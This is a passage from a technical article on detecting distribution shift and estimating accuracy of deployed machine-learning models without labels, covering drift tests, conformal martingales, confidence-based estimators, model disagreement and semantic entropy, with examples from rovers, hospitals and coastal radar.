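With the mildest Gaussian noise, a random speckle over the image, the model still got 68% of the images right, but the monitor rejected nearly everything. Frosted blur, which looks like the view through frosted glass, almost doubled the model's error rate. Yet the monitor rejected hardly more images than it did without distortion, and it missed 85% of the errors, presumably because this blur left all four properties close to their usual values. An engineer who had tested the monitor only on defocus blur would have concluded that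 it detects blur in general very well.

The scope monitor did badly on distorted images. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the runways the model reports, so it has nothing to examine when the model fails to report any.

### Whether hospital alarms coincide with lost accuracy

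Artificial distortions can show what a monitor misses, but not how often alarms on real data coincide with a loss of accuracy. Hospitals are a good place to study this because the diagnosis or outcome often becomes known later, and researchers can compare it with the alarms.

Kore and colleagues tested drift detection for a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They used 239,235 X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. An MMD test on image features and model outputs detected the drift caused by the first wave, with some delay, while the model's AUROC stayed about the same. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By that measure the alarm was false, but this AUROC was an average over the 14 conditions. In simulated shifts,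 such averages changed by less than 3%, while the scores for single conditions were more sensitive.

The monitor's sensitivity also varied in ways that Kore and colleagues could not explain. The monitor raised an alarm after a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but only after a 30% increase in patients over 65.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found that alarms coincided with worse predictions. Their model used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict who would die in hospital within two weeks. An MMD test on its outputs detected a shift when a model built on community hospitals' data was applied to academic hospitals, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. The detected shifts came with lower AUROC, a lower score on a second measure that gives more weight to the rare deaths,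 or both. For patients with respiratory disease, AUROC fell by 0.12 with the changes in blood testing. The monitor raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

Subasri and colleagues chose scenarios that they thought might be harmful, so their results don't show what share of alarms in everyday monitoring would matter. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an example from everyday monitoring at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for preventive nursing visits. Clalit's monitor detected a real change in the recorded values of LDH, an enzyme in the blood. Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the change. According to the paper, the drift could have affected the final score if LDH had been more important to the model, which implies that the drift made little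 difference.

Even with labels, people can disagree about whether a model has got worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the 2016–2017 data used to build it and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, but the average daily error in its bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, whereas the bed forecast depends on the probabilities themselves, which can all become too high or too low without changing the ranking. The 0.04 understates the error to expect on new data because it comes from the data used to build the model. Even so, a bed manager who relies on the forecast and a triage nurse who relies on the ranking could reasonably disagree about whether an alarm was false.

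Badea and colleagues showed that a monitor can detect drift that does no harm because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In two public X-ray classifiers, they altered the 1,024 numbers that each network computes just before its final layer. That layer computes 18 outputs as weighted sums of these numbers. Of the 1,024 independent directions in which the numbers can change, 1,013 leave all the outputs the same. In six tests that used only such changes, the outputs agreed to 13 decimal places, but an MMD monitor on a compressed version of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm every time. They could also hide a change from the monitor by making it in a direction that the compression discards.

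The same monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the ordinary image distortions tested, such as blur or reduced contrast. The size of the change it measured was no better than a constant guess at predicting how much the model's probabilities would worsen, but it was more useful for predicting losses in AUROC.

An input alarm is a reason to check the model rather than evidence that it has failed. Kore and colleagues recommend using one to decide when to collect new labels. A disconnected system often can't get them, so its operators receive the alarm but can't do the check that should follow.

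### Testing every day for years

If a monitor tests the inputs once a day at the 1% level, it has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each day when nothing has changed. Over three years (1,095 days), that comes to about 11 false alarms, and at least one is practically certain. An operator could instead divide the acceptable risk among the days, running each daily test at about the 0.005% level to keep the chance of any false alarm in three years below 5%. But the monitor would then miss many real changes, and the operator would have to know the length of the mission in advance.

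Simulation can give a less wasteful threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored four classifiers that screen requests to language models for harmful content. A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of requests without any shift, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima. The resulting threshold accounts for repeated testing, but only over streams of similar length and kind.

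In 86.8% of 800 runs with a constructed shift, the monitor detected the shift and raised no alarm on a matching unshifted stream. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 requests on average. The false-alarm rate on unshifted streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier, and Leong notes that these streams overlapped with the ones used to set the threshold. The shifted requests were mostly harmful and the reference requests harmless, so the experiment measured how well the monitor detects a large change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

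False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent when ordinary traffic was more varied than the traffic used to set the threshold. A rover could also raise more false alarms on its first varied terrain if its engineers set the threshold using images from a test yard.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

A *conformal test martingale* limits false alarms without needing to know the mission's length in advance. The monitor scores how strange each input is, then computes p, the share of scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. As long as the distribution of inputs has not changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

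An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that. In the version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use in *WATCH*, each input multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1 before seeing the input. With ε = −1, a strange input with p = 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average of p is 0.5 while nothing has changed, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bets are fair. A gambler who grows rich anyway is evidence of a change.

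*Ville's inequality* limits how often this can happen by luck. A gambler who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c units. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. If that happened with a probability above 1/c, the average wealth at the end would be more than one unit, which fair bets cannot produce. A monitor that raises its alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

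This protection delays detection. If p is 0.1 for every input after a change, a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on low values needs 9 inputs to reach 20 units (a 5% limit on false alarms) and 14 to reach 100. Real changes are usually less obvious and take longer to detect.

A long quiet period adds to the delay, because a gambler who keeps betting before anything changes tends to lose money. One input with p = 0.1 and another with p = 0.9 together multiply the wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. After 100 such pairs, the gambler would need 52 inputs in a row with p = 0.1 to get back to one unit.

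*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the starting unit among many gamblers, one of whom begins at each new input. The gambler who begins just after the change has lost nothing on earlier inputs, and Ville's inequality still holds because the stakes add up to one unit. Later gamblers have smaller stakes, so the delay still grows, but only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with this kind of guarantee can avoid logarithmic growth.

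The new method was compared with an earlier one on simulated scores. The earlier method's median delay in detecting a change was 24 observations when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 unchanged observations. In a test with photographs, 8,000 clean images came before the corrupted ones. The earlier method raised an alarm after 245 corrupted images and the new one after 51.

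Leong also tried a team of 50 gamblers, with a new one replacing the oldest at each step. Each newcomer brings new money, so the chances of a lucky win add up over time, and the theoretical limit on false alarms covers at most 50 steps. Leong acknowledges this and relies on measurement instead. For each classifier, false alarms occurred in at most 1% of 200 unshifted streams, but Leong drew those streams from the same 500 requests that formed the reference.

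With some monitors, the only guarantee is that false alarms will be far apart on average. Prinster and colleagues tested one with an average of at least 20,000 observations between false alarms. On medical spending data, it detected a change after 102 observations, compared with 116 for a monitor with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The first kind of monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so it suits a system that an operator can inspect and reset.

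All of these calculations assume that the inputs are independent draws from one source until the change, but successive images from a rover's camera are often related. Twenty in a row may show the same dark boulder, and a monitor that counts them as 20 separate surprises can raise a false alarm. Engineers can reduce the problem by using only images taken some distance apart, but the monitor then has fewer inputs and reacts more slowly.

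### Harmless changes and the need for labels

Ville's inequality limits the probability of an alarm only when the inputs have not changed. If winter light alters every image but the terrain model still performs well, an operator would consider an alarm false, but the inequality does not limit its probability.

*WATCH* tries to prevent such alarms by running two martingales. The main one scores each case by how far the model's prediction was from the right answer, so it needs labels. The other uses only inputs. When the input martingale detects a change, the software applies importance weighting to the old cases. If the model's errors match what the reweighted cases predict, the main martingale stays low. If it rises anyway, either the new inputs are too different for reweighting to work or the software has estimated the weights badly. If the main martingale rises while the input martingale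 stays low, the likely cause is concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on the medical spending data by changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The change was harmless, because the model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the reweighted one didn't. Under concept shift, which usually does harm, *WATCH* needed 116 observations to detect the shift on the spending data and 173 on a dataset about superconductors, compared with 537 and 803 for a method that tracks the model's errors directly.

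By October 2026, a correction to the published theory behind *WATCH* had added an assumption missing from earlier versions, that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap with help from Claude Opus 5, an AI model they used to review the theory. They say that the practical results still stand.

A system without labels can run only the input martingale, the half of *WATCH* that raises alarms over harmless changes and does not detect concept shift.

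### Slow drift and a reference that moves with it

Many martingale monitors add each new input to the reference. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but after a change the reference fills up with changed inputs. Suppose a reference holds 1,000 images and a camera fault makes every later image darker than all of them. The monitor ranks images by brightness from 0 (darkest) to 1, and at first the new ones rank near 0. After 1,000 faulty images, half of the reference is equally dark and the average rank of a new image is 0.25. After 9,000 it is 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from a working camera. If the monitor has not gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm by then, it may never do so.

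A fixed reference avoids this but is only a sample, and the gambler might profit from its quirks when nothing has changed. The earlier method that Liu and colleagues build on charges a tax on every bet to cover the possible error in the reference. With a reference of n scores, the error in any rank is, with 95% confidence, at most

√(ln 40 / 2n),

which is 0.14 for 100 scores and 0.04 for 1,000. If a change moves the average rank by less than this, the bets lose money on average and the monitor may never react, however long it runs. For bell-shaped scores, the smallest change it can reliably detect is about half a standard deviation with 100 reference scores and 0.15 with 1,000. The limit on false alarms also becomes weaker. A 5% limit, combined with a 5% chance that the reference is worse than assumed, allows a total of 9.75%.

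*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead has the gambler bet on the rank of the next input. As long as nothing has changed, the ranks of earlier inputs determine exact probabilities for that rank, so the gambler can bet against those probabilities directly.

Gradual changes are harder to catch if the monitor compares each week with the week before. Suppose dust on a lens dims the images by 0.5% a week. Each weekly comparison would show only that 0.5%, but after two years the images would be 41% darker. Comparing each week with the first would show the whole loss. Liu and colleagues tested gradual drift, but in their simulations the average score moved by 1.5 to 5 standard deviations within 100 observations, far faster than dust builds up on a lens. Their theory of detection delay covers only a sudden change to a new, stable state.

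Operators can keep both references, a recent one to catch sudden faults and the original to catch slow drift. The original will eventually also cause alarms for ordinary reasons, such as a change of season or new terrain, and someone must then decide whether to replace it. Subasri and colleagues could retrain their model after an alarm, using the known outcomes of patients from the previous 60 days. An operator who replaces the reference without any labels assumes that the model works in the new conditions, and the monitor will then treat those conditions as normal.

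## Can a model's outputs reveal its accuracy?

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. If a terrain model rates a patch 92% likely to be safe and 8% likely to be unsafe, its confidence is 92%. The model already produces these probabilities, so estimating accuracy from them takes almost no extra computation. Like the inputs, they can't reveal concept shift. For other kinds of drift, the estimates range from nearly exact to badly wrong.

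### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident on half of the patches and 60% confident on the other half, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first correct their confidence using labelled cases. *Temperature scaling* divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a number T. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing which answer ranks first. Engineers choose the T that makes average confidence match accuracy on the labelled cases. A simpler correction, *difference of confidences*, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy on those cases and subtracts it from every later average confidence. If average confidence was 97% and accuracy 94%, it subtracts three points.

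Both corrections come from old data and may not suit new data. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, average confidence after temperature scaling differed from the true accuracy by a mean of 6.0 points for natural shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mean error was 22 to 30 points on four datasets where the new images showed subtypes missing from training, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others.

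### Counting cases below a threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's error rate by counting the cases below a confidence threshold instead of averaging the confidence scores. Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 labelled cases. Engineers sort the cases by confidence and set a threshold with exactly 100 of them below it, say at 71%. If 230 of 1,000 new cases in deployment fall below 71%, the estimated error rate is 23% and the estimated accuracy is 77%.

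Some of the 100 labelled cases below the threshold may be correct. If 40 are, then 40 of the model's 100 errors lie above the threshold, and the total is still right because the two groups are the same size. ATC remains accurate in deployment only if they stay equal, and checking this requires labels.

The estimate becomes too high when new inputs cause the model to make more confident errors. Suppose a rover reaches loose dust that looks like bedrock, and the model rates it safe with 95% confidence. Of 1,000 new images, 230 fall below the threshold, and the model is wrong about 130 of them. It is also wrong about 270 of the 770 images above the threshold. Its true accuracy is 60%, but the estimate is still 77%.

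ATC's accuracy estimate was off by only 0.8 points on the natural ImageNet shifts. On the four datasets with missing subtypes, its average error was between 7 and 18 points, smaller than the other estimators' errors but still large enough to make a poor model look adequate. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple problem with one reliable feature and one misleading cue. They proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the cue's link to the answer changes. If the reliable feature's clearest cases also disappear, ATC overestimates accuracy.

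Engineers can replace the highest probability with another measure of confidence, such as *entropy*, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, showed that ATC's estimate depends only on how the measure ranks cases. With two classes, the common measures rank cases the same way, so they give the same estimate. With three, the rankings can differ, because probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same maximum as 50%, 30% and 20% but a lower entropy. The differences were small in tests on three sets of short texts, and Maaz and colleagues recommend using the highest probability.

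### Overconfident on common classes, underconfident on rare ones

A single correction for the whole model can hide opposite errors in different classes. Suppose a rover's terrain model answers "safe" 900 times, with 98% average confidence and 96% accuracy, and "unsafe" 100 times, with 62% average confidence and 80% accuracy. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 94.4%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the rover then reaches rougher ground and half of the answers are "unsafe", average confidence falls to 80% but accuracy falls only to 88%, even though each answer is as reliable as before.

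Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, found that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, makes a separate correction for each class the model predicts. They tested it on 197 shifts, mostly artificial corruptions of small photographs but also including seven collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in points.

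| Estimator | One correction | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The gain was larger for F1 scores, where the average error fell from 21 to 14 points. In a harder test using only images from the two rarest classes, separate corrections reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, but the estimates were still poor. Rare classes also have few labelled cases from which to calculate a correction, as with the 15 wheel-track images from Curiosity.

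### Radar in a changing sea

Confidence did much worse in a study of coastal radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) used radar recordings of two steel buoys and passing cargo ships at Yantai, China, and added a simulated target to the data. The detector had to distinguish targets from *clutter*, the echoes from the sea itself, which change with the waves.

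The radar made 71 recordings of 65.5 seconds each over three days in November 2022, in seas from fairly calm to rough. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. To keep easy recordings from dominating, they grouped the 560 results by the detector's true error rate and gave each group equal weight. The table shows the average error of each estimate in points, first for deciding whether a target was present and then for also identifying which of four types it was.

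| Estimator | Target or clutter | Four target types or clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| ATC (highest probability) | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Probabilistic optimal transport (POT) | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| POT with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based estimates became less accurate as the detector's error rate rose, so they were worst when an operator would most need a warning. In the two-class task, ATC with entropy gave exactly the same 27.1 points, as Maaz and colleagues' proof implies.

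An example shows what POT adds. Suppose half of the echoes in the labelled data contained a target. In a rough sea, the detector classifies 95 of 100 echoes as clutter and five as targets, each with 95% confidence. Its average confidence implies a 5% error rate. But if half of the echoes still contain a target, at least 45 of the clutter classifications must be wrong.

POT pairs the 100 outputs with 50 "target" labels and 50 "clutter" labels. With two classes, each pair's score is the probability the detector gave to the class other than the label, and POT chooses the pairing with the lowest average score. Here 55 pairs match and score 0.05 each, while 45 don't match and score 0.95 each. The average is 0.455, so the estimated error rate is 45.5%. The version with a threshold counts the pairs with high scores instead of averaging. Zang and colleagues proved that average confidence is equivalent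 to the same calculation using the detector's own answers as the labels. No other set of labels gives a lower error estimate, which helps explain why average confidence is so often too optimistic.

POT's advantage depends on the assumption that each class is as common as before. If most ships had left and only five of the 100 echoes contained a target, POT would still estimate an error rate of 45.5%, even if every answer were right. POT also misses errors that cancel out. If a detector misses 20 targets but classifies 20 waves as targets, its totals are still right, so POT gives the same estimate as average confidence. The assumption is plausible for a radar monitoring fixed buoys, but a rover's mix of safe and unsafe ground can change with every drive.

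### Disagreement between copies

Engineers can also train two copies of a model on the same data with different random settings, and estimate the error rate as the share of new inputs on which the copies disagree. It isn't obvious why this should work, since the copies can agree and both be wrong.

If 80% of a large set of such copies answer "safe" for each image in a group and 20% answer "unsafe", two copies picked at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the copies are also calibrated as a group, 80% of the images really do show safe patches. A random copy is then wrong with the same probability, 0.32, because it can answer "safe" about an unsafe patch (0.8 × 0.2) or "unsafe" about a safe one (0.2 × 0.8). The right answer varies in the same way as the answer of one more copy, so the rate at which copies disagree equals their error rate.

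*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proved this equality for copies that are calibrated for every class. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that groups of separately trained networks are well calibrated in practice, which makes the condition reasonable for data like the training data. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an operator most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data would require labels. If only half of the patches in the example are safe and the votes stay at 80 to 20, disagreement is still 32% but the error rate is 50%.

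Copies trained on the same data can also learn the same mistakes, which disagreement does not detect. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the estimate from disagreement was off by about 6 points on ImageNet but by 17.9 on Amazon product reviews. Average confidence after temperature scaling was off by only 2.4 on the reviews. Both copies used for the reviews started from the same pretrained language network, which may have made their errors more alike. Models with different designs might share fewer errors.

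*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) plotted many neural networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, and the points often lay on a straight line. The rates at which pairs of networks agreed on the old and new data often lay on nearly the same line. An operator can draw the agreement line without labels for the new data and use it to predict accuracy. Suppose pairs that agreed on 95% of old images agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agreed on 85% of old images agree on 65% of new ones. Each point of difference on the old images then corresponds to 1.5 points on the new ones, so a network with 94% accuracy on the old images should have about 78.5% accuracy on the new ones.

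The operator can check whether the agreement points form a line and reject the estimate if they don't. *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal, and it found the match between the two lines only for neural networks. Even when the points form a good line, the estimate can be wrong under concept shift, because concept shift leaves agreement unchanged.

### Several estimators on the same shifts

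*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing estimators on 18 sets of shifted images. The table gives the average error in points for four of them. The method in the last row is closely related to POT with a threshold.

| Estimator | Handwritten digits | Satellite images | Corrupted small photographs | Average of all 18 |
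|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.0 | 4.0 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| ATC (highest probability) | 10.3 | 2.6 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| Disagreement | 25.1 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 13.8 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 6.7 |

Each of these estimators is the most accurate in one column. Li, Zhao and colleagues' own method, which also uses a large outside model, had the lowest average error (6.5 points) but was the most accurate on only six of the 18 sets.

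The result for digits contradicts that of Garg and colleagues, who found that ATC was off by 2.4 points on shifted digits and average confidence by 14.8. The two teams used different networks, and Li, Zhao and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training. An operator therefore can't choose an estimator just because it did well on a similar dataset. The operator has to test it on their own model, with labelled examples of the shifts likely on the mission.

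### D3M

An operator may only want to know whether a model's accuracy has fallen, without needing an exact figure. Ordinary drift tests are poorly suited to this because they also raise alarms over harmless changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift harms performance.

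D3M gets its disagreement from a single network. The network's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of one fixed score, and the software can draw many alternative sets of answers from that range. It works in three stages:

1. *Train.* Engineers train the network, including its last layer, on labelled data. The average of its plausible outputs determines the answer the model gives in use.
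2. *Calibrate.* The software takes a batch of old inputs that were not used in training, say 50 patients. It draws 100 alternative sets of answers and records the largest share of patients on which any set differs from the model's own answers. It repeats this with many batches to learn what is normal.
3. *Deploy.* The software does the same with 50 new patients. If 95% of the old batches had a maximum disagreement below 18% and the new batch has 26%, it raises an alarm.

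The alternative answers indicate which cases the training data left uncertain. If most new patients are such cases, the model is more likely to be wrong about them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained one version on data from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other monitors. They trained another version on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly, and all of the monitors detected the harmful shifts, with D3M doing about as well as the best of the others. The main evidence that D3M can ignore a harmless change therefore comes from the first experiment.

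D3M gave inconsistent results on small batches. On a heart disease dataset with patients from different hospitals, it detected the harmful shift in 69% of tests with 50 patients, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. A test for drift alone detected the shift in 98%. On images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals, D3M detected the shift 89% of the time with only ten images.

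D3M suits a remote system because the software only has to run the model and draw samples from its last layer. It doesn't have to store the training data or retrain the model. But as with input tests, false alarms add up when an operator repeats the test.

The theory behind D3M assumes that there is no concept shift, and it doesn't establish that an alarm means the error rate has risen. An alarm suggests that other models, equally good on the old data, would answer the new inputs differently, but the deployed model may still be right. According to the June 2025 preprint, a rise in disagreement would prove that the error rate had risen if it were at least twice an assumed limit on the size of the shift, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreement is itself such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that limit. No real shift can meet the condition,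 so the case for D3M depends on its experiments.

### Learning to predict errors

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors, which can be easier than the original task. For example, if a terrain model is wrong mostly on shadowed slopes, the second model only has to recognise those slopes, without determining which patches on them are safe.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses the second model only to separate inputs with high errors from those with low errors. The method uses labelled data to look for a cutoff in the predicted error that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false discoveries below 20% of flagged inputs. A false discovery is an input that is flagged even though its error is low. In deployment, the software tracks the share of inputs above the cutoff and subtracts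 the false discoveries expected from the labelled data. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the earlier rate of large errors caught by the cutoff by a clear margin. The margin allows for repeated checking, as martingales do for input monitors.

The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors in the main experiments. Even so, across more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

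The results on natural shifts were less encouraging. Amoukou and colleagues trained each model on one US state's 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the method missed 52% of the harmful shifts, compared with 99% for the simpler method.

The limit on false alarms holds only if false discoveries do not become more common in deployment, which is impossible to check without labels. The error predictor may also miss new kinds of error. If the labelled data contain no failures on loose sand that looks firm, for example, the predictor has no examples of that error to learn from.

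Methods that observe the real errors can drop these assumptions. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that limits false alarms under any kind of shift, including concept shift, but needs the right answer after each decision. The monitor is a martingale that bets on the model's errors instead of its inputs, so steady winnings are evidence that the error rate is above a permitted level. It can track several model settings at once, such as different warning thresholds, and reject those that have become too risky.

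A rover could use this method only on ground it drives over, because it never measures slip on the patches it avoids. The alarm would come too late to keep the rover off the patch that triggered it, but it could prevent the next mistake.

### When a model adapts itself

Some systems respond to drift by adjusting the model in the field with unlabelled inputs. One technique, *entropy minimisation*, changes the model's parameters so that it assigns more probability to one answer for each new input. This sometimes improves accuracy, because it can move the boundary between two classes away from clusters of similar inputs. But entropy also falls when the model assigns more probability to the answers it already gives, whether or not they are right.

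Suppose a terrain model is right on 60% of new images, with an average confidence of 62%. Adaptation raises its average confidence to 95% without changing any of its answers. Its accuracy is still 60%, but the estimate based on average confidence is now 95%. ATC fails as well. If its threshold is 71%, many images that used to fall below it are now above it, so the estimated error rate drops. High confidence, which was at least some evidence of accuracy before adaptation, may now show only that the adaptation worked as designed.

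Resetting the threshold with stored labelled images does not solve the problem, because those images show how the adapted model's confidence relates to its accuracy in the old conditions, while the software raised its confidence on images from the new ones. Zang and colleagues also warn that adapting a detector using its own wrong answers can make errors accumulate, and they recommend estimating performance first and adapting only after a substantial decline. An operator can also keep an unadapted copy of the model and compare the two to see which decisions the adaptation changed, but without labels the operator can't tell whether the changes were improvements.

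## What does it show when a model agrees with itself?

An operator can also ask a model the same question several times or in several forms and compare the answers. If a terrain model rates a patch of sand safe in one image and unsafe in another taken a moment later, the operator can tell without a label that at least one answer is wrong. Agreement shows much less, because a hundred "safe" ratings may all come from the same mistake, such as having learned that smooth ground is firm.

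Suppose a rover photographs 200 patches twice each and the model gives conflicting answers for 30 of them. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%) are wrong. The answers in each of the other 170 pairs agree, but both could be right or both could be wrong. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

### Repeating a question

A terrain classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so running it twice on one image does not test its accuracy. A language model's answers can vary because it picks each word or part of a word partly at random. *Self-consistency* is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If a model calculates a crew's water needs ten times and gets 84 litres seven times, its self-consistency is 70%.

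Taking the majority answer can improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority of 15 answers is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 21% and 2%. More repetitions make the majority answer more likely to be the one the model tends to give, whether or not it is right.

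*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments in which majority voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It attributes such gains to slips in reasoning, which differ from one attempt to the next. When a model lacks a fact, its attempts tend to fail in the same way, and a vote can't correct them.

Agreement also depends on the temperature, which works as it does in temperature scaling but applies to each word the model picks. Suppose a model chooses between two words and picks the first 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it picks that word 84% of the time, and at 0.2 about 99%. The more likely word is the same at every setting, so the extra agreement is no evidence that the word is right.

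### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting identical answers works when the answers are numbers, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model gives ten explanations for a pain in an astronaut's side: "kidney stone" four times, "renal calculus" three times, "a stone in the kidney" twice and "strained muscle" once. Only four of the ten answers share the most common wording, but nine mean the same thing.

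*Semantic entropy* measures how much the meanings vary. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Here the groups hold 90% and 10% of the answers, so H is 0.33. If the model had answered "stone" five times, "strain" three times and "infection" twice, H would be 1.03. If all ten answers had the same meaning, it would be zero.

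Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D. They treat consistently wrong answers, such as misconceptions learned from the training data, as a separate problem.

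*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on trivia and science questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for ranking wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary, so the errors can look more reliable than the right answers.

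That weakness follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also found that such errors don't become rarer as models grow. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors was therefore self-consistent, and repeating a question cannot reveal those errors.

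*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a clinical safety gate. Tan and colleagues' results support using it to withhold high-entropy answers, but not to approve answers just because their entropy is low.

### Frames and quantities that must fit together

A moving camera photographs the same ground several times, so software can compare a model's estimates from one frame to the next. If the model estimates that a rock is 30 cm tall in one frame and 60 cm in the next, at least one estimate is wrong. Matching estimates are only weak evidence that the model is right, because successive frames are nearly identical and the same shadow may cause the same error in all of them. Comparing views from different sides of the rock is a harder test.

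Some systems average their outputs over several frames to stop them flickering. This may improve accuracy, but it also hides contradictions between frames. Engineers who want to use those contradictions as a warning have to keep the unaveraged outputs.

Software can also check quantities that are related by geometry or physics. Suppose a model estimates that a rock is 10 metres ahead, and the rover drives 2 metres straight towards it. The model's next estimate should be 8 metres. If it is 9 metres, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, although the check can't identify which. Real measurements are never exact, so engineers have to decide how large a mismatch should count as an error.

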